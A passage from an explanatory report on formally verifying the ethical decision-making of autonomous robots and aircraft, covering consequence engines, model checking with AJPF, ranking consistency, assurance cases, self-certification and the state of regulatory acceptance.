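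The proof also assumes that the table is correct. If a camera missed someone walking through the crops, the agent could follow its ranking perfectly and still land on that person.

### Robots that predict consequences

The Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots with a "consequence engine", an onboard simulator that predicts what would happen to the robot and to nearby people or robots if it took a given action. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes two versions. The first ran on e-puck robots, divided their surroundings into a grid and evaluated every possible action. The second ran on NAO humanoids and evaluated only a sample of actions. Both scored each action by how close it would bring a human to danger, the robot to danger, and the robot to its goal.

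Numerical scores do not suit a model checker that works with discrete beliefs, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a version of the e-puck system that uses logic to compare outcomes by how severe they are and whether they would happen to a human or the robot. According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), the three researchers created a language for describing consequence engines as agents, rewrote a version of the Bristol case study in it, and used AJPF to check how the engine operates.

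AJPF thus checked a new program that makes the same kind of choice, not the software on the e-pucks. The proof also takes the simulator's predicted outcomes as given, and these rest on simplified assumptions about where people are going and how they move. If someone changes direction, both of the predictions the robot compares may be wrong, even if it chooses correctly between them.

In a later version, the laboratory used a BDI program written in Python to make the ethical choices of a NAO robot, while a second NAO stood in for the human. Its comparisons had to produce a usable ranking, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose that a robot ignores differences of less than 10 cm in how far its options keep a person from danger, and then prefers the option that brings it closest to its own goal:

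| Option | Person's distance from danger | Robot's distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | 1 m |
| B | 38 cm | 2 m |
| C | 46 cm | 3 m |

A beats B because the person's safety is nearly the same and A brings the robot closer to its goal. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because it keeps the person 16 cm further from danger. Each option loses to another, so the robot has no best choice.

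Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, give informal proofs that their own comparisons between options are antisymmetric and transitive, so the rankings cannot form a circle. Antisymmetric means that two different options cannot each rank above the other, and transitive means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. The proofs assume that the measured distances are consistent. For instance, if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first must be closer than the third.

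### Whether the ranking is right

A critic could accept these proofs but object that they show only that a robot follows its ranking. If the aircraft's designers had told it to choose the plan that breaks the fewest principles, and to consider how serious the breaches are only to settle ties, it would land on the busy road whenever it could not reach the airfield. AJPF could still prove that it followed its ranking.

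The objection is correct. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected about their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. They describe two broad categories of ethical property from their own work and challenge other researchers to find a more systematic approach.

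Experts can at least compare a robot's choices with their own. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* describes an "ethical Turing test", proposed by Anderson and colleagues, in which an ethicist faces the same dilemmas as the machine. The test checks the ranking as well as the program, but it covers only the dilemmas that the testers choose, and two ethicists may disagree.

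An explicit ranking makes such disagreements easier to find before anyone uses the robot. A model checker could list every combination of available plans in which the aircraft lands on the road, and people could judge whether they accept those choices. They might notice that the example's principles ignore how likely or severe a harm is, so the aircraft would destroy a warehouse to avoid a tiny risk of a minor injury. Its designers could add probabilities and amounts of damage, but they would then need to decide how much damage outweighs how much risk, which the proof would not settle.

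### How a proof enters an assurance case

A certifier needs an argument that connects a proof to the safety of the whole machine, and an assurance case sets out this argument. Many engineers draw it in the Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly developed in 1998. In this notation, a goal is a claim about the system, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution is the evidence for a claim. The notation also has boxes for context, assumptions and justifications.

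For VEC123, the top claim might be that the aircraft avoids any single aircraft approaching it head-on. An engineer could divide it as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor detects the intruder far enough away | Flight trials of the sensor | The trials resemble the weather and traffic in normal use |
| The agent starts to avoid any intruder it believes is there | AJPF proof | The agent's program runs on the aircraft as it did in AJPF |
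| The planned turn keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart | Flight simulation | The simulated aircraft turns like the real one |

Setting out the argument this way reveals that none of the three claims limits the agent's delay. The proof shows that the agent eventually responds, but the planned turn works only if it begins in time. The engineer therefore has to add a fourth claim, that the agent responds within a certain number of seconds, and support it with measurements on the aircraft's computer.

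Engineers usually produce such evidence separately and then refer to it in the assurance case. If they later change the software, nothing prompts them to rerun the model checker, so the assurance case may still cite an old result for a claim about the new program. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with the RoboChart method described earlier, which generates formal statements from requirement templates, checks them and adds the results to the assurance case.

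Yan and colleagues start from an assurance case whose lower claims still lack evidence. A claim that the software meets a requirement leads to a narrower claim that a particular method has verified it, and tools supply the evidence for the narrower claim. FDR and PRISM do the model checking, while the theorem prover Isabelle can prove the absence of deadlock by reasoning about a model's operations. If the model changes but the requirements do not, the whole process can run again without an engineer. They use templates partly because earlier attempts to translate requirements with large language models had limited accuracy.

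The method has been tried on several systems, including a mail delivery robot, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that removes screws and adapts when it meets a new type. Another proposal is to build the method into robots that change their own software. The robot would update its assurance case before adopting a change and reject the change if it compromised safety.

This would give an assurance case a more active role than in the Continuous Assurance Framework, where engineers decide how to replace doubtful evidence. But the automatic part covers only the lowest claims, so somebody would still have to reconsider the argument above them. For example, if the screw-removing robot met a screw that held a battery under pressure, the software might satisfy every requirement on its list even though none of them covered batteries.

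### Certification as a legal judgement

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) stresses that certification is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate means that the law treats a system as safe enough and its remaining risk as acceptable. It does not guarantee that the system is safe.

Certifiers commonly assume that engineers can list a system's hazards beforehand and that the list will not change during the system's life. Fisher and colleagues doubt this for autonomous systems, which may meet an almost unlimited variety of situations. Testing cannot easily make up for an incomplete list. The usual limit in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the earlier calculation, supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure,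 or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A proof about an agent cannot show that an aircraft meets the limit either, because it gives no failure rate for sensors or engines.

Fisher and colleagues also propose self-certification, in which a robot checks whether it remains within the limits of its certificate. If it detects that it has left those limits, or is about to, it can act to stop the problem getting worse, but despite the name, it cannot issue itself a new certificate.

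The robot's agent would consult two main descriptions. A "safety model", taken from the original certification, lists the limits and assumptions on which the safety argument rests. A "self model" describes the robot's components and how each should behave. For example, it might specify that a sensor sends 20 readings a second. If the rate falls to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and then tell the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors.

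VEC123 would suit this approach. The 500-foot result covers sensor ranges down to about 16,700 feet, so its safety model could include that figure. If heavy rain reduced the range to 15,000 feet, the aircraft would be outside the conditions of the proof and should slow down or land. But a sensor does not report aircraft it fails to detect, so the agent would have to estimate the range from something else, such as the weather. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate.

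When a robot reconfigures itself by replacing a component, it has to update its self model, but the limits in its safety model came from an assessment of the old configuration. Even a new sensor that matches its description perfectly might invalidate the reason for one of those limits.

### What regulators have accepted

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) considers what regulators would need. It examines what verified, reliable behaviour requires and how much of this automated verification can already do. It then proposes a roadmap towards regulatory guidelines, with separate challenges for researchers, engineers and regulators, and illustrates it with case studies from seven domains. The roadmap is a plan for creating a route to certification and does not give manufacturers a procedure to follow.

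Standards give guidance on how to show that a system complies with regulations. According to the 2018 paper on self-certification, standards and regulators generally did not address autonomy. The paper named two exceptions: BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design and use of robots, and a series on ethically aligned design that the IEEE, an engineering association, was then developing.

Work on agent verification has had some influence on standards. In a submission to a national research assessment, the University of Manchester stated that BS 8611 cites the paper by Dennis and colleagues on the search robot and the satellites. The university also described the paper as a basis for standards efforts at the IEEE and at BSI, the British standards body. This is the university's account of its own research, and a citation in a guide does not mean that a regulator has approved a robot based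 on a proof.

Aviation authorities have relied on a human who is responsible for the aircraft. The 2014 study of VEC123 quotes guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization that a remote pilot is essential for an unmanned aircraft flying near other civil aircraft. Webster and colleagues therefore assume that a remote pilot can always take control from the agent. Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, reported that safety clearances for unmanned aircraft still required a qualified operator, who was ultimately responsible. They found no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make a pilot's decisions and proposed a preliminary one for a single decision, choosing where to land.

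The work described here includes no case of a regulator accepting such a proof for an autonomous robot in service. VEC123 flew only in simulation, and the self-certifying robot was a design. Webster and colleagues wrote in 2014 that one reason for slow progress was that manufacturers wanted settled regulations before investing in autonomous aircraft, while regulators were reluctant to write them before such aircraft were in routine use.
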